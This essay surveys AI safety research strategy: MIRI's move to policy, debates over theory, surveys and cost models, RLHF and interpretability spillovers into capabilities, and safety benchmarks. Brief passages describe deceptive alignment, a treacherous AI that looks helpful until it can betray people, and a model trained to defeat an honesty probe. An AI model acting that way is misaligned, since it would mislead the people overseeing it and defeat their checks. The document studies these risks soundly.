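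In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy programme that came after MIRI's theory work had "largely failed". People sometimes misread the remark as a verdict on the theory. MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022, though it did not try to expand it.

In 2023, MIRI made policy and communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It did so because it had concluded that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress before someone built a dangerous system. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. Governments and the public had also responded to warnings better than MIRI expected.

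Yudkowsky and Soares went further than some of their colleagues and thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They thought it should first find ways to make people smarter, then let those people solve the problem. On that view, an extra theorist today adds almost nothing, even if few others are working on the problem.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the update. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better suited to research in the longer term and should keep a substantial focus on it. She wanted more of that research to support regulation, for example by working out how to measure whether a system meets a safety standard.

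In the comments, a reader questioned whether anyone had tested the theoretical approach properly. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop original approaches to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, which was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The reader hoped that people with different assumptions might make similarly sudden progress on alignment. As with preference theory, there have been too few attempts to tell whether the problem is hopeless.

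MIRI closed the Agent Foundations team in 2024. That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding. He had also lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the decision about the team and the search for a new job. In a field this small, one organisation's decision can interrupt or end several careers at once.

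MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, more than three times its annual budget at the time of Open Philanthropy's first review. About seven people worked on communications, and MIRI described its remaining in-house alignment research as "a small amount". It projected spending $2.3 million on research in 2026, most of it on governance.

Donors supported MIRI's new direction. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from MIRI's December fundraiser, another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Good Ventures, which had funded the cautious grants of 2016 and 2017. He gave MIRI far more after it had largely stopped doing theory. MIRI's posts from autumn 2026 are still about policy and include a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance.

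One MIRI employee, speaking personally in 2025, still considered the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. An employee has an obvious interest in saying so, but the opinion is compatible with MIRI's decision to close the team. Research that is a good investment when there seem to be decades left can be a poor one when there seem to be nine years.

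### The case for more theory

Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda is one of the closest things to a formal theory of preferences for AI, disagreed with MIRI's change of direction. In an interview with Will Petillo, she argued that even successful regulation only gains time, which someone then has to use, and she considered theoretical foundations the most important use of it.

The first of Kosoy's two main arguments for theory over experiments with current models is about generalisation. Language models learn largely by imitating people, and a system that only imitates people may be fairly safe. But she thinks humanity will need AI systems powerful enough to defend it against other, dangerous ones. Such systems would have to make plans far beyond anything in the human examples they learned from, and nobody understands deep learning well enough to know whether they would still behave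 well.

Her second argument is that the theory has to cover humans as well as AI systems. A theory that covers only neural networks can't define what it means for a machine to learn a person's values, because a person isn't that kind of neural network. This part of her programme comes closest to what the LessWrong commenter asked for.

Kosoy has reasons to favour theory apart from these arguments. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund have paid for her research, and she says her strengths are in mathematics, not policy. She also expected AI that threatens human existence to be several decades away. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought theory would be least useful if advanced AI came soon and from deep learning. So the two sides disagree partly about how much time is left. Someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years has less reason to accept Kosoy's conclusion, even if they find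 her mathematics convincing.

Some theory has since found a government sponsor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a funding programme called the Alignment Project, and AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out one of the areas in which it wants research. It has four parts:

- **Training dynamics:** how a model changes during training, and whether anyone can predict early on that it will turn out badly.
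- **Generalisation:** why a model behaves as it does in situations unlike its training.
- **Oversight and preference learning:** how people can reward good behaviour when they can't judge the behaviour themselves.
- **Robustness:** how to limit the harm from rare failures, including those that an attacker provokes.

One question in the second part builds directly on Kosoy's research. Much existing theory describes ideal learners that no real computer could run, such as one that considers every program that might explain its data. AISI asks for a theory of learners that can run in a reasonable time, so that proofs about them would apply to real systems. Such a theory would answer Dewey's complaint that existing theory takes too much computation to use.

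The third part shows how theorists can work on methods that developers might adopt soon. In *debate*, AI systems argue about an answer to help a person judge it. Theorists have shown that, under certain assumptions, some versions of debate produce honest answers in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in 10,000 and a system gives a million answers, about 100 are dishonest, and one of them could be a fatal medical recommendation. AISI asks whether anyone can keep the error rate that low once a system is in use, and whether it is possible to limit what the system can do in the remaining cases.

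Almost none of this is about preferences under reflection. The questions on preference learning are about getting accurate judgements from people who can't check a system's work, not about what those people would want after long thought. The agenda also lists what a funder hopes researchers will discover, so it is weaker evidence than a review of finished work, but it does weaken the general claim that nobody pays for theory. A mathematician willing to work on current training methods now has a public funder to apply to, and far more options than one who wants to study reflective preferences.

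### Surveys

Surveys cover more people than grant reviews, but their questions are cruder. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has several times asked authors at leading machine learning conferences whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". About half of the respondents chose "more" or "much more" in 2016, and about 70% did in 2022 and again in 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 results, from 2,778 people, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

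The question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks, beyond any safety gains from making AI more capable, so respondents weren't just asking for better AI. Most people who received the survey didn't answer it, and those who did may care more about safety than their colleagues. The result also doesn't show a preference for theory, since someone who wants more safety research may want all of it to be experimental.

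In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers. About two-thirds disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research if it might also advance capabilities. AE Studio had argued for more work on neglected approaches, and many respondents presumably do research that could improve capabilities, so they have an interest in considering such research acceptable. The answers show that respondents are willing to risk advancing capabilities, but not how much they think alignment research advances them.

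### Two attempts at a calculation

*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (Jordan Arel, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of the value of work on reflection. Arel uses *optimal reflection* to mean the best feasible process for humanity to decide what to do with its long-term future. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition. Another is the Long Reflection, a proposal by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord that humanity make itself safe from extinction, then spend centuries or longer thinking before it does anything irreversible.

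In Arel's preliminary model, extra work on optimal reflection is plausibly five times as valuable as extra work on AI safety. Arel published the draft to find reviewers and doesn't endorse any of its conclusions. Arel also has some personal investment in the subject, having written an unpublished book on a related idea.

The draft summary includes a break-even case, in which the two kinds of work are equally valuable. Humanity has a 44% chance of avoiding extinction and a 33% chance of reflecting well, good reflection makes the future ten times as valuable, and progress is equally easy on both. A simple formula reproduces these numbers. Let p be the chance of survival, q the chance of good reflection if humanity survives, and M the factor by which reflection multiplies the value of the future. The expected value of the future is then

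p × (1 + (M − 1)q).

Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (1 + (M − 1)q), and raising q by one point adds 0.01 × p(M − 1). With Arel's figures, both come to about 0.04. Even as M approaches infinity, work on reflection is only a third more valuable than work on survival. A larger M makes both more valuable, because people can reflect only if they survive.

The fivefold advantage therefore can't come from the size of the benefit alone. Arel says the deciding factor is how much easier progress is in the more neglected field, and estimates that about 1,200 people work on AI safety and at most 100 on optimal reflection. The table starts from the break-even case and changes one input at a time.

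| Change to the break-even case | Value of extra reflection work compared with extra safety work |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Reflection makes the future infinitely more valuable | 1.3 times |
| The chance of survival is 90% | 2 times |
| The chance of good reflection is 10% | 2.1 times |
| Safety has 12 times as many people, with square-root returns | 3.5 times |
| Safety has 12 times as many people, with logarithmic returns | 12 times |

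The answer depends heavily on how fast returns diminish, as in the comparison between preference theory and machine learning. It also depends on whether optimal reflection is as tractable as AI safety, setting aside the size of the field. Arel admits that optimal reflection lags behind in governance, where AI safety already has realistic proposals for policymakers. A few people writing about a Long Reflection may find many easy ideas but have no way to get any government to adopt them.

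The estimate also doesn't apply directly to preference theory, because the 100 people include anyone working on institutions that might help humanity decide wisely, and most of them don't do formal work. Preference theory is even more neglected, with only about 10 researchers, but a formal theory would be only one contribution to good reflection.

Demand for such work may be higher than the head-count suggests. Arel reports on a March 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to find the most effective ways to do good. Participants split almost evenly on whether it is more important to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. If many of them act on the second view, the work will become less neglected, and the advantage of adding a researcher to it will shrink.

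Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) uses the value that American officials commonly place on reducing the risk of death, about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over 20 years, it could be worth spending around 5% of national output every year to remove it.

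The simple version of Jones's model assumes that the money eliminates the risk. His full model allows for less effective spending, and in most of the cases he considers, it still justifies spending at least 1% of output a year, even when giving no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion, over 2,000 times the Longterm Wiki's rough estimate of technical safety funding.

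The most uncertain inputs are the size of the risk and how much of it spending can remove. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the $100,000 becomes $10,000. If money can also remove only a tenth of the risk, the value falls to $1,000. Dewey and Kosoy's disagreement about theory is over how much of the risk spending can remove, which is an assumption in Jones's model.

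## Safety research that also advanced capabilities

Safety research reduces risk less if it also brings dangerous AI closer. This would especially disappoint someone who left machine learning for safety because they thought AI was moving too fast. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed and AI companies then used to turn language models into popular products.

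### How RLHF works

People can often recognise a good answer even when they can't say exactly what makes it good. RLHF turns these judgements into training data:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. If someone asks it a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with five more questions, because lists of questions also appear on the internet.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person picks the better of two.
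3. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, r. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%.
4. Developers adjust the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. They usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the original model, which might otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well.

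The formula in the third step is the Boltzmann model of human choice with two options and β set to 1.

Developers can also train a model by *imitation*, in which people write good answers and the model learns to produce similar ones. How much RLHF sped up AI depends partly on how much better it is than this simpler method.

### Where it came from

Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who assessed MIRI's theory for Open Philanthropy in 2016, first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He contrasted this with trying to write down the human utility function formally, so he had considered something like preference theory and chosen a different method.

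He expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well only until it could do serious harm. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to remove that objection.

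Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real ones. The project went surprisingly well, though a prototype with language models that year looked less promising. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and his team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

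### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after that release, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on the method. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called these wild guesses.

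He thought the effect was small for several reasons. Few people worked on safety, they weren't trying to accelerate AI, and they were joining a field where each extra person already added less than the last. Imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF. The more profitable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it.

He weighed this against the gains for safety. Researchers could now fix ordinary failures and find out whether the deeper ones were real, instead of arguing about them in advance. More ambitious proposals such as debate also need a system that learns from an expensive human judge, so researchers had to get one working anyway.

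Christiano also doubted that a delay would last. If the lack of RLHF had held companies back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would have risen more suddenly once they realized this. He thought most of the effective safety work would happen when researchers had systems close to posing a serious risk, so he cared more about avoiding a sudden jump at that point than about adding time earlier.

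### The replies

One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. He thought people were mainly responding to a free, convenient chat interface and to progress in language models that few had been following.

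The critic was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion, so the $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano probably agreed with that. Christiano estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the $10 billion would go more directly into building AGI and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

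Readers also tried to work out what RLHF had added to the product. Two of OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. One reader, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a large improvement from the original model to 002 but a much less clear one from 002 to 003.

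That seems to support Christiano, but the evidence is weak. The original model was based on GPT-3 and the other two on the stronger GPT-3.5, so human feedback can't account for all of the large improvement. Since 002 had already learned from human ratings, comparing it with 003 tests only the reinforcement learning step. The comparison provides little evidence about what would have happened if nobody had trained language models on people's ratings.

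The critic pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which behaved aggressively towards some users. One well-informed reader guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, imitation had produced something much harder to sell. Another reader thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself far more than other models trained without RLHF. A third suggested that RLHF only modestly improves a model's best answers but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. If so, both sides could be partly right, because a company may refuse to release a model that is usually excellent but occasionally threatens its users.

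Another reader objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. But doing it sooner also brings forward any harm. If his team brought RLHF forward by two years, companies could sell better chatbots and researchers could study the method's failures two years earlier. If the true figure is six months, both effects are about a quarter as large. So if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work mattered less, but that alone doesn't make a harmful project beneficial.

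The balance could still improve if the early years were worth more to safety than to business. Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, which supports his case. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had gone poorly with models of GPT-3's quality. He had expected methods like debate to become interesting with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. He thought the most convincing argument against his work having had much impact was that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked in the meantime on methods that suited smaller models.

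Critics also question how much safety RLHF provides. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, points out that people will give the same rating to a sincerely helpful AI and one that is helpful only until it has a chance to betray them. RLHF makes both more common relative to rude or incoherent behaviour, but it doesn't favour the sincere AI over the treacherous one. Christiano answered the worry about hidden problems by saying that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak human judges, and study what goes wrong.

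I find Christiano's argument that RLHF research had small effects more convincing than his argument that it helped safety on balance. RLHF is useful to customers because it makes a model do what people ask, which was also its purpose as safety research. His team couldn't have designed experiments that served the safety goal without also making models more useful to customers.

### Interpretability and new model designs

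Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. *Interpretability externalities case study* describes how their findings influenced the design of new models, even though the work seems further from commercial use. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had studied *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Professor Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Professor".

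In December 2022 another group published a design called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, and said that the work on induction heads had inspired it. Most language models use *attention*, which compares every word in a text with every other, so the computation grows with n², where n is the length of the text. In H3 it grows with n log n. Going from 1,000 words to 100,000 multiplies n² by 10,000 and n log n by about 167. A later design called Hyena built on H3 and also drew on the induction heads work.

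Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One knew of no such advance that had lasted in the largest models, where adding computing power usually helps more than clever design. But the same reader noted that because so few design changes last, a single successful one could have a very large effect. A few failures are therefore weak evidence that interpretability research is harmless.

A critic of interpretability thought it would help capabilities more than safety because capabilities research is easier and has more people looking for ideas to use. Another reader doubted this reasoning. If there are already many easy ways to improve a model, one more adds little, whereas a workable method in a field that has none could help a great deal. This is the argument from diminishing returns, applied to ideas instead of people. The argument fails if safety is so hard that the new idea doesn't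 help there either.

The critic advised researchers to study what models value instead of how they work in general. He preferred *activation additions*, a method that changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. He thought broad studies would mostly turn up findings that help capabilities, because those are easier to find. The opposing view was that narrow studies solve only the problems researchers already know about.

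In 2023 this became a debate about publishing. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of MIRI supported interpretability but wanted researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance capabilities. He suggested a network across organisations in which people could share such findings freely after promising not to use them to advance capabilities.

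*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* concluded that there was no general answer, and that the decision depends on how much a particular result helps safety and how much it helps capabilities. One commenter favoured invitation-only workshops because capabilities research has more people and stronger incentives. Another would withhold a result only when there was a specific reason for suspicion, as physicists had with nuclear fission. A researcher who also commented thought barriers to publishing would do more harm than most spillovers into capabilities, because interpretability needed to grow into a normal academic field. He told junior researchers to worry less, since a first paper rarely has much effect either way.

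Later evidence makes it harder to call interpretability harmless. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Some of that study concerned *attention sinks*, positions in a text, often the first, that receive a surprising amount of a model's attention regardless of which word is there. A system that drops the oldest words to save memory can start to write badly. Keeping those few positions prevents this and takes little memory. The essay defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis by people who only wanted better models. It also urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement, which is the outcome that worries Soares.

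Using interpretability during training carries a different danger. Suppose developers build a probe that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether it is telling the truth, then reward the model for high honesty scores. One commenter on Christiano's post expected such a model to score better on the probe than a second model trained only to give the same answers. The first model would have learned partly to score well on the probe, and developers could no longer rely on the probe to detect its lies.

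### Choosing a topic with fewer spillovers

Byrnes tries to limit spillovers through his choice of topic. He expects future AGI to work more like a brain than like a language model. Such a system would have a learning algorithm, which gives it knowledge and skill, and a reward function, which determines what it ends up wanting. In people, the reward function makes pain unpleasant and makes food attractive to someone who is hungry. It depends mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

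A better understanding of the brain's learning algorithm would help anyone build a more capable system, whatever they wanted it to do. Byrnes studies the innate drives instead, because he expects that research to contribute less to capabilities. He wants to know how the brain makes kindness and fitting in feel worthwhile for their own sake, and how to write a reward function that does the same for an AI, which nobody knows how to do yet.

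His topic could still affect capabilities. A machine that reliably cared about its users would be worth a lot of money, as RLHF was, so companies might build such machines sooner. But they would first need the learning algorithm, which he isn't helping them find. If language models lead to dangerous AI before anyone builds a brain-like system, his research may have few spillovers and little benefit.

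Preference theory advances capabilities only when developers can turn it into a training signal. Researchers can't use a theorem about what a person would want on reflection to make a model write better code, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on utility eventually helped to justify a training signal.

### Keeping research private

*2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that most of MIRI's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them.

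MIRI explained the worry with two examples from mathematics. *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so a programmer knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, so there would be no reason to hide it. Probability theory alone can't classify a photograph of a cat, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which example its own results would resemble. It added that the danger would be smaller if AGI was close, because nobody would have time to build new capabilities on MIRI's ideas.

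MIRI also adopted the policy because it expected its research to go faster overall. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided some lines of thought because they might later have to worry about the consequences of publishing, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. MIRI thought that most of its unfinished ideas were no use to outsiders and took a long time to explain.

MIRI listed substantial drawbacks to keeping its research private. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less criticism from outsiders, and give donors less to judge it by. Other safety researchers would have to do without its results and might waste time rediscovering them. Maintaining privacy also took work.

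Some of these drawbacks were slow to appear. Soon after the policy began, MIRI's own *2018 in review* (2019) reported that research had "continued apace" and that recruitment was going better, with three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser. By December 2020, Soares had judged that the programme had largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of it to know why, so they couldn't easily learn from the failure or try to repair the ideas. Nobody can say whether secrecy prevented any advances in capabilities.

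That last difficulty affects all of these histories, because nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI's safety team didn't work on RLHF. The cases are also a poor sample. People tell the story of RLHF because it changed products so much, and H3 is known as a spillover because its designers said what had inspired them. People rarely write histories of safety papers that had no effect on capabilities, or of spillovers that nobody acknowledged. So these cases show that large spillovers can happen, but not how often they do.

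### What a lost day costs

Suppose a safety result brings dangerous AI one working day closer. A field of 1,000 safety researchers then loses 1,000 researcher-days, or about four researcher-years at 250 working days a year. In general, if N people work on safety and the result brings dangerous AI d working days closer, they lose Nd/250 researcher-years. If the result also saves them S researcher-years of work, it helps on balance only when

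S > Nd/250.

If there are N researchers, a result that saves S researcher-years breaks even when it brings dangerous AI d = 250S/N working days closer. With 1,000 researchers, a result that saves 20 researcher-years does more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI more than five working days closer.

The next table applies this to the estimates from the RLHF dispute, counting "a few days" as three working days. The second field size is roughly what technical safety would reach if it kept growing at its recent rate for ten more years.

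| Estimate | Working days lost | Researcher-years lost with 1,000 researchers | Researcher-years lost with 4,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work in 2017–2020 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 5–20 | 20–80 | 80–320 |
| His critic, for ChatGPT | 40–80 | 160–320 | 640–1,280 |

If RLHF made 1,000 safety researchers 10% more productive for a year, they gained the equivalent of 100 extra researcher-years. By Christiano's estimate, that more than justifies his own work, but by his critic's estimate it is not enough to make up for ChatGPT.

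Most researchers are much less influential than Christiano. Suppose there are 11,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, about the ratio in the conference papers, and capabilities research has constant returns. Each capabilities researcher then brings dangerous AI closer by 1/11,000 of a year for every year of work, so the safety field loses 1/11 of a researcher-year. Even a safety researcher who advanced capabilities as much as an average capabilities researcher would therefore cancel only about 9% of an average safety researcher's contribution, and would have to advance capabilities 11 times as much to cancel all of it.

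Christiano may have done more than that. If he sped up progress by 0.3%, he contributed as much to capabilities as 33 average researchers in a field of 11,000. His safety work would have to equal that of three average safety researchers to offset this. Spillovers are therefore a serious concern mainly for the few projects that change how everyone builds AI, and a newcomer's first paper is unlikely to be one of them.

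This calculation assumes that an extra safety researcher is as productive as the average one. If output at any given time grows with the square root of the number of people, an extra researcher adds only half the average. Losing a day is then equivalent to losing eight years of an extra researcher's work instead of four, so the acceptable spillover is half as large.

The effect of speeding up AI also depends on which day of safety work is lost. Christiano pointed out that few people were doing anything to reduce AI risk in 2018, so making the world notice AI sooner meant losing little safety work. This is right if the safety field grows in response to AI progress, because the field then has as many people at each later stage of AI development as it would have had anyway. If the field grows at its own pace, the lost day comes at the end, when the field is largest.

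A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* thought the important period starts when people understand the basic route to AGI and ends with strong superintelligence. He guessed that each doubling of its length could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If so, a spillover does little harm if it only makes the period start sooner, but it can do a lot if it shortens the period. A lost day also matters less if researchers can't do the important work until they have more advanced systems to study.

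But adding people doesn't speed up some research. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Teams can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year projects. The other 100 are in four projects that each take 25 years and can't be split among researchers. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If research brings AGI two years closer, alignment can't be finished in time, even if the same research saves hundreds of researcher-years on the parallel projects.

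Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. His numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much real work has this form. A reader of his note added that people can reach almost any conclusion about the balance, and that researchers will tend to reach the one that favours their own work.

Preference theory probably depends more on long lines of thought than most safety research does. Armstrong needed his theorem about behaviour before he had a reason to look for partial preferences, and ten more theorists might not have made that work go ten times as fast. If so, preference theorists have more to lose than most safety researchers when other safety research advances capabilities, although their own work is among the least likely to do so.

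## Measuring whether a method improves safety or only capability

It is hard to know whether a method's spillover into capability outweighs its gain in safety, because most estimates of either are guesses. Some researchers have tried to measure both by testing models, but they first have to decide which tests measure safety and which measure capability.

### Intent, topic and effect

People sort AI research by its intent, its topic or its effects, and the same work can be classified differently under each. One example is research on *critics*, language models that look for mistakes in another model's output. This research is part of *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, cites a result in which critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

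If research is classified by intent, work on a critic counts as safety research when its developers want to catch a misbehaving model, and as capabilities research when they want cleaner training data. Two teams could write identical code and have their work classified differently. Developers can also easily claim a safety intent. A company could train the largest model in the world and call it safety research because it plans to study the model afterwards.

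If research is classified by topic, critic models count as safety research no matter who builds them, because most lists of safety topics include scalable oversight. This rule is the easiest to apply, and the counts of safety papers relied on something like it. But it would hide the ways safety research can also improve capabilities. Ngo expects oversight methods to become important for producing training data, because people will find it harder to label AI outputs correctly without help.

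If we classify research by its effects, work on critics counts as both safety and capabilities research. Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research this way, because the effects often appear late. Early physicists, for example, studied the motions of the stars and ended up with laws that apply to everything on Earth. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may consider most existing safety research useless or harmful.

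He adds that most machine learning research is what he calls *applications research*, which has neither effect because it improves performance in one narrow area and is unlikely to generalise. If he is right, the ratio of 11 other papers to each safety paper greatly overstates the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher.

Ngo prefers to sort research by its style. He asks whether it aims at average performance or at rare, severe failures, and whether it tries to make something work, describe behaviour, or understand the thinking behind it. Making models larger is engineering for average performance, so he places it in the capabilities corner of his table. He places agent foundations in the opposite corner and scalable oversight in the middle. He admits these placements are subjective. They may help someone choose a topic, but they don't measure what any particular method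 does.

### The safety–capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging a method by its effect on the balance between safety and capability. In their example, a researcher starts with model A. One method produces model B, which is safer and equally capable, and another produces model C, which scores higher on both. B is a clear improvement, but C may not be, because a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents and also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

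They describe the aim as improving a safety–capabilities ratio but give no formula, and a literal ratio would mislead. If a model scores 60 on safety and 50 on capability, its ratio is 1.2. A method that cuts capability to 40 would raise the ratio to 1.5 even if safety stayed at 60.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure and report how a method affects both a safety score and standard capability tests. For example, more accurate image models tend to be better at *anomaly detection*, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model learned from. But Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection without much gain in accuracy.

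They also designed an *x-risk (existential risk) sheet* for researchers to assess their own papers. It has 15 questions, six of them about the balance between safety and capability. Some ask for a written answer, and others have a box to tick, where a tick is usually a warning sign.

Hendrycks and the other developers of *representation engineering* completed a sheet for their own method. The method finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them to change what the model does. These are some of their answers, shortened.

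| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the work reduce existential risk? | People can read and control an AI's "mind", for example to give it compassion |
| Which failures does it address directly? | Mainly deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals |
| How does it improve safety more than capability? | It nudges the behaviour of a fixed model, so it doesn't improve general capabilities in any broad way |
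| How might it hasten capabilities or danger? | People may worry less about deceptive alignment, so companies or countries may race harder |
| Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill in people? | Box left empty |
| Does it advance safety by advancing other capabilities? | Box left empty |

The answer about racing is candid, and no benchmark would have revealed that danger. But the answers about the balance between safety and capability leave out a more direct way the method could increase capability. Ngo notes that people can use interpretability methods of this kind to get more capable behaviour out of a model. The developers also tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a model can do better on those questions simply by knowing more.

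A second sheet, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), answers the question about balance with: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Readers can't check this because they can't see what the researchers removed. The answer also doesn't show whether others could use the remaining ideas to improve capabilities.

Researchers know their own methods best, but they also want to publish them, and the sheet doesn't require anyone else to check their answers. A completed sheet is therefore weak evidence that its claims are true. It is most useful when researchers commit in it to a claim that others can test, such as that nudging a fixed model brings no broad gain in capability.

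### Safetywashing

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika were part of a team that wanted to replace such verbal arguments with statistics (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. The team examined whether more capable models score higher on safety benchmarks anyway. If they do, a company could claim progress on safety just by training a larger model.

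The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models (trained only to predict text) on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most.

With only two benchmarks, positively correlated, the weights would be equal and the capabilities score would be (z₁ + z₂)/√2, where z₁ and z₂ are a model's two scaled scores. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. With 12 benchmarks, the capabilities score captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to at least 4.85, the score of the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

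Finally, they compared the capabilities score with each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. This depends only on how each test ranks the models. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. If the rankings are identical, ρ is 1, and if one is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1. Here is an invented example with five models, where rank 1 is the lowest score. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

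| Model | Capabilities score (rank) | Truthful answers (rank) | Jailbreaks resisted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 (1) | 31% (2) | 80% (4) |
| B | −2 (2) | 28% (1) | 85% (5) |
| C | 0 (3) | 40% (3) | 60% (2) |
| D | 2 (4) | 52% (4) | 70% (3) |
| E | 4 (5) | 60% (5) | 55% (1) |

For truthfulness, only A and B change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks, Σd² is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 36 and ρ is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. A company that trained a larger model could expect a better truthfulness score without doing any safety research, but a worse score on jailbreaks.

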